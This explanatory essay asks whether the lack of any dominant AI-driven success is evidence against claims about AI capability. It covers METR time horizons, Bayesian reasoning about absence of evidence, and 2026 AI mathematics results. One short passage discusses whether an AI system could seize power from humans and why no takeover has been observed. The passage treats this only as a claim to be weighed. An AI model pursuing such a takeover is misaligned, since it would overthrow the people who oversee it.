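# Does the lack of a dominant AI-driven success count against claims about AI's capability?

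## The argument and the claims it is aimed at

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) say that their systems can already do much of the work of skilled professionals, and many expect them to do the rest within a few years. Critics often reply that if AI could write software as well as a good programmer, there would be far more new software, and if it could do office work, someone would have built a huge company without office staff. They say that neither has happened, so the systems must be weaker than their developers claim.

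A *capability claim* is a statement about what an AI system can do if someone uses it well. What the system has changed in the world is a separate matter. A *dominant success* is a result of using AI so large and so one-sided that outsiders could not miss it, such as one firm taking over an industry. People who give the reply above infer, from the absence of any dominant success, that some capability claim is false. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

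1. A system this capable would produce finished, valuable work.
2. Someone would put it to use at scale.
3. That user would keep enough of the gain to dominate.
4. Outsiders would see the result and credit AI for it.
5. No such result exists.

So the system is not this capable.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premises 1 to 4 cover the steps between a capability and a visible dominant success: finished work, adoption, capture of the gain (how much of the benefit the user keeps instead of passing it on to customers and rivals) and visibility. If any of these steps fails, the absence of a dominant success is unsurprising, even if the system is as capable as its makers say. Premise 5, by contrast, is a factual claim that can be true in one month and false a few months later. In conversation, people tend to state the first and last premises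 and skip the middle, which makes the argument sound stronger than it is.

Four versions come up again and again. The programmer Mike Judge asked in 2025 where all the new software was, if AI tools really multiplied what programmers could do. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), argues from money: employers pay people upwards of $50 trillion in wages, and an AI that could truly stand in for those people should be easier to take on than any new hire. Others ask to see the one-person company worth billions. And some people who doubt the dangers of AI point out that no AI has taken over the world, or come close. (There is also a cousin of the argument that looks at how AI companies behave. The essay *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* collects more than a dozen examples, such as the thought that OpenAI would not bother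 selling ads if it were about to build a superhuman mind.)

Some people who are convinced of AI's capability share the sceptics' premise that, if AI is so capable, the economy will not stay normal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI in 2026 that people inside the field, Clark included, find the technology's abilities "impossible to reconcile" with an economy that stays normal. Clark is sure of the abilities and so concludes that the economy will not stay normal for long, whereas the sceptics conclude that the abilities are not there because they are sure the economy is staying normal.

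### Four strengths of capability claim

"This capable" in premise 1 can stand for at least four different claims, and the absence of a particular AI-driven success bears on each differently.

The weakest claim is that AI is good at bounded tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and a result that someone can check. As of December 2026, this is hard to dispute. The leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, work as agents, which means they use tools to carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision. They write and repair large programs, and AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics.

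The best-known measure of this kind of ability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon": the length of task, in the time a human expert typically needs, that an AI completes half of the time. The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success can be written as

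p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, since p comes to exactly one half when t equals h. Someone who wants 80% reliability has to settle for shorter tasks on the same curve, of length h / 4^(1/b).

In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This finding applies to work with checkable answers.

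The time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, not by how long an AI can run on its own. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person would. An agent can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is new to the project, more like a freelancer on the first day than a colleague who knows the code.

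The work-week figure is also uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to a 40-hour work week, that would give a range of about 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. None of this does much to weaken the claim that AI is good at bounded tasks, which would hold up fairly well even at 17 hours.

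The lack of a dominant AI-driven success also barely counts against the claim that AI can complete well-specified, week-long tasks half the time. A system with that ability would still need people to decide what is worth building, write the specification, catch the failures and find the customers, so Premise 1 is not true of it. Researchers can test this ability directly, so nobody has to infer it from the state of the economy.

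The claim that AI is **able to replace a remote worker** is much stronger. A remote job involves vague instructions, colleagues, and months of accumulated context, and METR says explicitly that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR tested agents mostly on software tasks with automatic scoring, and the agents did worse on the messier ones.

The evidence from November 2026 mostly supports that caution. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers, and the staff considered none of the results useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra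 at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small employer with demanding work, but this test is much closer to the actual question than a benchmark is.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI's time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. Figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies imply horizons, at 80% reliability, of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Those multiples are probably somewhat too high, because they compare real requests from employees, a few of which perhaps nobody could have fulfilled, with an extrapolation rather than with anything METR measured. But OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse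 on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so the direction of the gap is not in doubt.

For this claim, some of the missing successes start to matter. If AI could do remote jobs for a fraction of a salary, employers would buy it instead of hiring people, so disappointing revenue at the AI companies would be real evidence that it can't. The missing giant company is weaker evidence, because every competitor could hire the same AI worker on the same terms, so premise 3 would fail. The missing takeover is close to irrelevant, because the ability to do a remote job doesn't usually enable someone to seize power.

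**"A country of geniuses in a data center"** is a phrase used by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI that has the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners or better, can use the same computer interfaces as people who do digital work, and runs in many copies at once. In the early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei readily accepted that the lack of a dominant success counts against the claim that AI this capable already exists, saying "we would know it" and "We don't have that now."

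In the same conversation, Amodei guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or perhaps as many as five. These statements, which seem to conflict, are consistent if people can recognise such a system by watching it work, well before the revenue arrives. In that case, the lack of trillions in revenue, or of a giant company built by AI, is good evidence that no country of geniuses has been at work for the past several years, but poor evidence about whether one came into existence last month.

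Models have improved a lot since that interview. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI now does some of the research. A doubling is a very large effect for one company, but outsiders could easily miss it because Anthropic had parts of the report redacted. Still, public models fall short of Epoch's standard for an employee, so they are not yet at the level of Nobel laureates.

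**Able to seize power.** The strongest claim is that an AI system could take control from humans against their will. Here the "someone" in premise 2 who puts the ability to use would be the system itself, and it would have to be inclined to do so. The absence of a takeover is therefore evidence against the ability and the inclination together, but little evidence about the ability alone. The absence of a dominant commercial success may be stronger evidence against this claim about present systems, because an AI that could outmanoeuvre governments could presumably have made its owner extremely rich first. But most people who worry about takeover are talking about future systems, and nothing that is absent in 2026 can refute a claim about those.

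People also tend to exaggerate claims when they repeat them. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He later told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and some other places, that it was "a very weak criterion", and that listeners had heard a prediction that companies would no longer need 90% of their programmers. There are several stages between those two predictions. AI might write all of the code, then do 90% of the whole job, including the testing and the memos, and then do all of today's job while programmers move on to managing it. The fact that many programmers still have jobs refutes the prediction listeners heard, but not the one about lines of code.

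### Why "transformative" is a trap

Much of the debate uses none of these four phrases and asks instead whether AI is "transformative". Holden Karnofsky gave the term its usual meaning in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Transformative AI* contrasts this definition, which is based on effects, with "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", which refer to what a system can do.

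"AI is now transformative" is therefore false, because no such transition has taken place. The sceptic needs no premises about adoption or capture, because the word is defined by the effects that are missing. For the same reason, the argument shows little about capability. A system able to do most of the world's jobs would not be transformative if it sat unused. A much narrower system could be if it sped up one important area of science enough, a possibility Karnofsky deliberately left room for. A person who concludes that AI can't do the work because it isn't transformative has confused effects with capability. Defenders make the reverse mistake when they cite impressive abilities as proof that the transformation has happened.

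Karnofsky thought that the short definition left too much to judgment and added a longer one, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first concerns only ability and requires AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages. The second concerns effects and requires surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI technology to become the main driver of a transition on the same scale. The third combines the two. It requires AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some new technology, and it requires that technology to be widely credited, eventually, as the main driver of such a transition. This third condition therefore includes a version of premise 4, about visibility and credit. Karnofsky expected AI that met the longer definition to meet the shorter one as well, but noted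 that neither strictly implies the other. Because the clause about jobs concerns only ability, a lack of effects doesn't show that AI fails to meet it without an argument for premises 1 to 4.

Later writers have mostly focused on how big the effects have to be. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x risk* requires only significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, and whether AI already meets that standard is debatable. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser suggests a higher bar. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change following the industrial revolution was much larger than any from the Black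 Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. As of December 2026, AI has done nothing close to that scale.

Open Philanthropy had put the chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Muehlhauser also explains in a footnote that the impact need not have arrived by then, so long as it was more or less locked in. On that reading, transformative AI could exist for years before the transition it causes, so nobody could rule it out by looking at this year's economy.

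## When an absence counts as evidence

A common reply to the sceptic is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* traces the earliest known use of that motto to an 1895 dispute about glaciers. A critic saw no ridge of sediment of the kind a glacier should leave at its front, and suggested that some foreign rocks scattered over England were instead anchor stones left by Danish pirates. The geologist Thomas Sheppard answered with the motto and credited it to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell also argued from an absence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land in question, and Bell replied that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, but only a few doubtful ones had been found.

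Bell's position makes sense if an absence is informative only when people had good reason to expect the missing thing. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) concluded that the examples logic textbooks treat as fallacies are merely weak arguments. Probability theory gives a way to work out how strong the evidence from a missing AI success is.

### The rule

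*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Suppose a bear visits on half of all nights and leaves tracks on nine visits out of ten. On nights when it stays away, a large dog leaves similar tracks one time in a hundred. Over 200 nights, the bear will come on about 100 and leave no tracks on 10 of them. It will stay away on the other 100, and 99 of those will have no tracks. The snow is therefore clean after 109 nights, and the bear came on only 10 of them, so finding clean snow lowers the chance that it visited from 50% to about 9%.

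The same reasoning works for any claim. Let C be a capability claim and S a success that people might expect if C is true. P(C) is the probability someone gives to C before checking for S, and P(S | C) is the probability of S if C is true. By definition,

P(C | no S) = P(C and no S) / P(no S)

and the probability that C is true while S is missing is P(C) × P(no S | C). That is the step that picked out the 10 bear nights without tracks. The claim "not C" has a matching pair of equations. Dividing one result by the other cancels P(no S) and leaves

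P(C | no S) / P(not C | no S) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(no S | C) / P(no S | not C)]

This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. The left side is the odds on C after someone has looked for S and not found it. The first bracket on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the cabin, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, so even odds on a bear become about one to ten.

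P(no S | C) is 1 − P(S | C), so the likelihood ratio is below 1 exactly when S was more probable if C is true than if C is false. A missing success counts against a capability claim only in that case, and it counts more the further the ratio is below 1. If S was equally probable either way, its absence is not evidence for or against C.

Stephens adds two conditions that are easy to forget. Somebody has to have looked, because a person who never checks the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. And background knowledge can cancel the evidence. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is no longer a sign that the bear stayed away. A company that hides its use of AI would have the same effect. (An AI takeover raises a stranger problem, an *observation selection effect*, because some versions of it would leave nobody to notice.)

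Snow without footprints is strong evidence that nobody has walked there, but a gap in the fossil record is often weak evidence of extinction. Palaeontologists long thought that the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period because they had found no later fossils. Then in 1938 someone caught one off South Africa. If a surviving species had, say, a 2% chance of leaving a fossil that anyone would find, the lack of fossils should have lowered a 50% estimate of its survival only to 49.5%. Elliott Sober argued in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence* (2009) that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false, since even such a gap is some evidence, but that it persists because people see no harm in treating a very small difference as none.

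### Four links multiplied together

Deciding whether a missing AI success is more like clean snow or more like a missing fossil requires an estimate of P(S | C), which is hard to guess in one go. Historians have a similar problem when a source doesn't mention an event. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out a method by the philosopher Timothy McGrew, who breaks the guess into three smaller ones. If the event happened, how likely is it that the writer noticed it? If the writer noticed it, how likely is it that they recorded it? If they recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know about it? Multiplying the answers gives the chance that historians would have a record today if the event had happened.

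Under this method, an argument from silence weakens quickly as the three probabilities fall. If each is 0.9, silence raises the chance that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, which still makes every step more likely than not, the chance stays below 60%. Milstead applies the method to a Victorian critic, Walter Cassels, who argued that the early bishop Papias didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John because the historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. That argument depends on two writers, so it has six steps. If each step has a probability of 0.6, the silence provides almost no evidence that Papias didn't know the two Gospels.

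For AI, the steps are the four links between a capability and a visible dominant success:

P(S | C) = P(finished work | C) × P(adoption | C and finished work) × P(capture | C, finished work and adoption) × P(visibility | C and all three earlier links)

Each probability assumes that the earlier links have held. It would therefore be a mistake to base the capture link's probability on all AI products, since most of them never reached use at scale.

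The following numbers are illustrative. In both cases, the starting probability of C is 50% and P(S | not C) is 0.01. The second probability is above zero because a firm might dominate with a weaker system through luck or good marketing.

| | Modest claim | Strong, long-available capability |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Adoption | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Capture | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Visibility | 0.7 | 0.95 |
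| Chance of S if C is true | 0.063 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood ratio if S is missing | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Probability of C if S is missing | 49% | 26% |
| Probability of C if S appears | 86% | 98% |

If the modest claim is true, no single link is very unlikely to hold, but the chance that they all hold and produce the success is only about 6%. The absence of the success has a probability of 0.937 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. Someone who started at 50% confidence in the claim should therefore end at 0.937 / (0.937 + 0.99), or about 49%, which is almost no change. For the strong capability, the absence has a probability of only 0.35 if the claim is true, and the same calculation gives 26%, a serious loss of confidence but far from a refutation.

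Sceptics usually point to several missing successes at once, and these can together be moderately strong evidence even if each is weak. Suppose there are ten industries in which AI of the modest kind might have produced a dominant firm, each with a 6.3% chance, and that the outcomes are independent. The probability that none of them has one is 0.937^10, or 0.52, if C is true, and 0.90 if C is false. Seeing no dominant firm in any of the ten then lowers the probability of C from 50% to about 37%.

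If ten industries each lack a dominant AI-built firm, those outcomes probably aren't independent. If an AI-built firm can't dominate one industry because its rivals can rent the same model, the same thing will happen in the other nine, and all ten absences are only slightly stronger evidence against AI's capability than one. They would be stronger evidence if the firms had failed to dominate for different reasons.

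### Why an old silence weighs more

People can conclude from an absence that something hasn't happened yet or that it never will. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), a psychological study of how people learn from absences, separates these two conclusions. It starts from the Bayesian prediction that people should learn more from an absence the less probable it was. The passage of time is one of the main things that make an absence improbable.

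Suppose that once a capability exists, successes of some kind arrive at a constant rate of 20% a year, meaning an average of 0.2 successes per year. The chance of seeing none after *t* years is then

P(no S after t years | C) = e^(−0.2t)

which is 0.82 after one year and 0.37 after five. (The figure for one year is slightly above 0.80 because the average of 0.2 allows for an occasional year with two successes.) If such a success would practically never happen without the capability, someone who began at 50% should be at 45% after one silent year and at 27% after five. Each further year of silence multiplies the odds by another 0.82.

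Assuming a constant rate from the first day favours the sceptic, because companies need time to buy a new tool and reorganise around it. If no success of this kind could arrive in the first two years, its absence during those years has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Five years without a success then provide only three years of evidence, and the probability falls to about 35% rather than 27%. The result depends heavily on the length of the adoption lag, which is an empirical question.

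*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) describes a similar pattern in "constant hazard" questions, such as whether a head of state will die or a conflict will break out before a given date. As the date approaches and nothing happens, good forecasters lower their estimates a little at a time, while those who jump straight to zero to save effort end up overconfident. The estimates fall partly because less time is left, so even a forecaster who was certain of the 20% rate would give a lower chance of a success by 2030 as 2030 came closer. A falling forecast for a one-person company worth billions therefore need not mean that forecasters have lost confidence in the AI.

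Some defenders instead argue that after a long absence, a success must be overdue. They are sometimes right. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses searches in which each failure lowers the total chance of success but raises the chance of success on the next try. For example, suppose a key has a 50% chance of being in one of a coat's ten pockets, all equally likely, and is otherwise lost. The first pocket searched has a 5% chance of holding it. After nine empty pockets, the chance that the key is in the coat has fallen to about 9%, but the last pocket's chance of holding it has risen from 5% to that same 9%.

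The argument that a success is overdue assumes a deadline, and there is none if a capable AI would produce successes at a constant 20% annual rate. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI has the capability should give a success in the coming year a probability of about 9%. After five years without one, that probability falls to about 5%. A defender who makes this argument therefore needs a reason to think there is a deadline, such as evidence that adoption takes about six years and that five have passed.

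### What a better model resets

The time without a dominant success should be measured separately for each capability, not for AI as a whole. If a model released three months ago is the first that can do some kind of work, the lack of a success in 2024 was equally probable whether or not the claim about this model is true, so only the last three months count as evidence. If the claim is true and a success has a 20% chance of appearing each year, the probability of seeing none in three months is 0.95. Seeing none would lower someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to 49%.

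This gives defenders a good answer to many versions of the sceptic's argument in 2026. At the doubling rate METR reports for checkable work, the length of task AI can finish grows tenfold in a year, so most of the lack of a dominant success so far reflects much weaker systems.

The same answer is also easy to abuse, since a new model comes out every few months and somebody could use each release as a reason to ignore the lack of successes so far. Discounting that earlier evidence is justified only if the new model can do something that the success needed and that older models couldn't do. If a product failed because nobody trusted the company selling it, a model that is better at mathematics is no reason to discount the failure. Even when a new model does justify discounting earlier evidence, adoption rarely has to start over. Firms that have already connected their systems to an older model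 can often switch to a better one fairly quickly, so the next success should come sooner than the first would have.

A new model's abilities don't vindicate a claim made about an older one. Someone who said in 2023 that the models of that year could replace most office staff has to explain why more than three years have passed without the results that claim implied, whatever today's models can do. If the same person then made the same claim about every major release, the earlier failures should lower the probability we give the latest claim before considering other evidence. They are little evidence about the new model, but they are some evidence about the person's judgment.

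### "The numbers are invented"

Nobody has measured the four links for a capability whose existence is in dispute, so a critic can fairly say that the calculation is still a guess. Historians face the same problem. Milstead quotes John Lange, who wrote in 1966 that it may be impossible to determine how likely a historian is to know of a given event, and that historians have to rely on hunches. Milstead replies that they can still use a range of probabilities, from the lowest to the highest that anyone could reasonably accept.

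Trying a range of numbers helps here. For the modest claim, someone sympathetic to the sceptic might raise the probabilities of the four links to 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. The success then has a 25% chance if the claim is true, and its absence lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 43%. With links of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the probability stays within half a point of 50%. People who disagree about all four numbers can therefore agree that the absence is weak evidence against the modest claim. They will agree much less about the strong capability. A defender who puts its links at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8 also ends at 43%, well above the 26% in the table.

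One low probability is often enough to make the absence weak evidence, because the product of the four links can't be larger than its smallest factor. If both sides accept that the capture link is no higher than 0.3, the success had at most a 30% chance, even if the other three links were certain. Its absence then can't lower the claim's probability from 50% to less than 41%. The absence is strong evidence only if all four links are likely, so a sceptic has more to establish than a defender does.

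Strevens (2008) takes the objection further in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober. The chance of finding a fossil of an animal that did exist depends on where it lived, what ate it and where people dig, and scientists disagree about all of these. They can agree that finding no fossil counts against the animal's existence, but not on how much. Strevens argues that this agreement is worthless unless they also agree to some extent on how strong the evidence is.

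Strevens also shows that this problem affects a discovery less than an empty dig, and the same applies to AI. Suppose the last three links have the same probabilities whether or not C is true, and only the finished-work link differs, at 0.6 if C is true and 0.095 if it is false. If S appears, the three shared links cancel, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.095, or 6.3, whatever anyone thinks about adoption, capture and visibility. If S is missing, they don't cancel, and the ratio is 0.95 with the modest values for those links and 0.63 with the high values from the other column of the table. So a success can settle an argument about C between people who disagree about how the economy works, but what they conclude from a missing one depends mostly on that disagreement.

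Strevens reads the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as meaning that absence is not *objective* evidence, the kind on which scientists can be expected to agree. He admits that this doctrine may go "a little too far", and it does seem too strict for AI. People have to decide what to believe about AI systems before anyone has perfect measurements, and they can still learn something from a range of 26% to 43%.

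### "There is always an excuse"

The other objection is that a defender can lower the estimate for a link after the fact. Suppose a company announces a system with the strong capability in the table, and no dominant success follows. Its supporters then say they overestimated capture, which was 0.05 rather than 0.8. That one change cuts P(S | C) from 0.65 to 0.04 and raises the probability of the capability claim from 26% to 49%. A defender could make the same kind of excuse with any of the four links.

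Yet some excuses are true, so each should be judged by whether there is evidence for the lower number besides the absence itself. Brewer gives an example from geology. Certain rocks that seem to form only when one tectonic plate slides beneath another are absent from the record before about a billion years ago, and Robert Stern concludes from this that the present episode of plate tectonics started late. Geologists who prefer an earlier start reply that erosion removed the rocks, or that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster. The erosion explanation has a consequence that geologists can check. Stern argues that erosion would have affected the different kinds of rock differently, so their frequencies shouldn't rise and fall together over time, but they do.

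Brewer concludes that scientists are right to treat an absence as evidence even when they had little reason to expect a find, because doing so pushes them to examine their assumptions. That is a good reason to investigate an absence, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. For AI, each explanation for the missing success can be tested by checking what it implies. If no company dominates because the gains went to customers and rivals, prices should have fallen or rivals should have improved. If adoption is merely slow, use should still be rising.

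Stating the numbers in advance helps protect against convenient excuses. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about the trials in 1631. A wicked life was taken as proof that the accused was guilty, and so was a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Someone who watched a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments and might have found it plausible. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

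The mathematical rule behind this is that the probability of a claim must equal the average of the probabilities someone might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | no S) × P(no S)

In the strong case, someone who gives the claim a 50% probability should expect to see S with a probability of 33%. If S appears, the claim's probability rises to 98%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 26%. Weighted by their likelihood, these two results average to the original 50%. In the modest case, there is a 96% chance that S doesn't appear and the claim's probability falls very slightly, which is balanced by a 4% chance that S appears and the probability jumps to 86%. Whatever the numbers, if the absence of S lowers the claim's probability, its appearance must raise it.

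This constrains defenders, because lowering the probability of a link also lowers the predicted chance of a dominant success. A supporter who says that the probability of capture was only ever 0.05 is also saying that a dominant success had only about a 4% chance, and shouldn't have been telling investors to expect one. It constrains sceptics just as much. Suppose that a one-person company worth billions does appear, and a sceptic who used to cite its absence now says that luck and hype could easily have produced it without any great capability, with a probability of perhaps 0.5 rather than 0.01. That may be correct. But if the sceptic had used 0.5 from the start, the company's absence would have lowered the probability of the strong claim from 50% to 41%, not to 26%, so the sceptic was giving that absence too much weight.

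## Which expected successes have appeared and which are missing

Premise 5 is that no dominant success exists. Anyone can check this against the record, but the answer depends on what counts as dominance, and people on both sides tend to decide that after seeing the result.

### What would count

Most of the events people cite in this debate don't meet the definition of a dominant success, because they don't come from using AI, they aren't large and one-sided, or outsiders could miss them.

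A large increase in output usually doesn't amount to dominance, because the gains aren't one-sided. App stores have seen a surge of new apps, for example, but if AI lets every developer produce more, no developer needs to pull ahead of the rest. The surge is still some evidence that the tools work, and it contradicts the claim that there was no new software at all.

*AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Lovable, a European company whose product lets people build software by describing it, reached $500 million in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) faster than any previous European technology company. A company can grow that fast and still have a tiny share of the software market, so fast growth alone doesn't show dominance.

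A high valuation is even further from dominance, because it reflects what investors expect a company to earn later. Nolan reports an analysis by the investment firm Accel of the 86 companies in Europe and Israel that have reached a $1 billion valuation since 2023. Seventeen of them, about 20%, did so within two years of being founded, compared with 5% in earlier years. This shows that young companies can now raise money on very good terms, which might be because they are coming to dominate their markets or because investors are excited. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, a record for a private company, only weeks after valuing OpenAI at $852 billion. Two rivals with such similar valuations are nearly the opposite of a one-sided result, and both became valuable by selling AI, not by using it to take over another industry.

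A monopoly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dominant AI-driven success. A company may have a market to itself for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a patent or a government licence. A trading firm that used AI to make most of the profit in its market would be a dominant success even if a hundred competitors survived.

Famous results are the hardest case. When someone uses AI to prove a well-known conjecture, the proof is highly visible but may have no effect outside mathematics. The past year has produced several such proofs.

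### Discoveries

In 2023 Patel asked Amodei why language models, which had memorised more or less everything people have written down, hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. The question became one of the best-known versions of the sceptic's argument.

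Carl's *Is AI good for science* sums up Amodei's answer as "not sure, but scaling will change it", meaning that models will be made bigger and trained on more data with more computing power. The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and that nobody had asked them. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), he was less sure and noted that Patel had still not received a good answer. *AI Daydreaming*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, took the absence seriously and looked for a cause. A chatbot does nothing between questions, whereas a person's mind keeps wandering and sometimes stumbles on a link between two ideas, so Gwern suggested paying for models to do the same.

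Patel's version of the argument is much stronger than the one about missing companies, at least for mathematics, where the four links mostly hold automatically. A proof is finished work once it has been checked. Nobody has to adopt it or profit from it, and if it solves a famous problem, the news will spread widely. If the models of 2023 or 2024 had been able to solve famous open problems, someone would very probably have used them to do it, so the absence of such proofs was good evidence that the models couldn't.

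Some of the expected successes appeared in 2026. On May 20, OpenAI announced that a model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns distances between points. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Over the summer, Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. OpenAI then published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made real progress for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. The complaint is fair, but even if OpenAI had failed on nine problems for every one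 it solved, each solution would have cost only $20,000.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions of the problem the institute accepts.

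OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how it did this. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. The researchers also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved one version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and periodically shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after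 the first agents started. Rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, the total would be about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. People chose the problem, divided up the versions and decided where to concentrate the effort, but the agents found the proof. According to the same account, OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem that week and reported solving one, which gives a rough idea of the failures.

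The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had been studying related problems for almost a year with a lot of help from AI. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI started only after news of their work had reached it, and that it didn't answer when asked whether its model had trained on their sessions with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The dispute matters a great deal for credit but much less for capability, since the pair had solved a different version of the Euler problem and had no proof of Navier–Stokes to copy.

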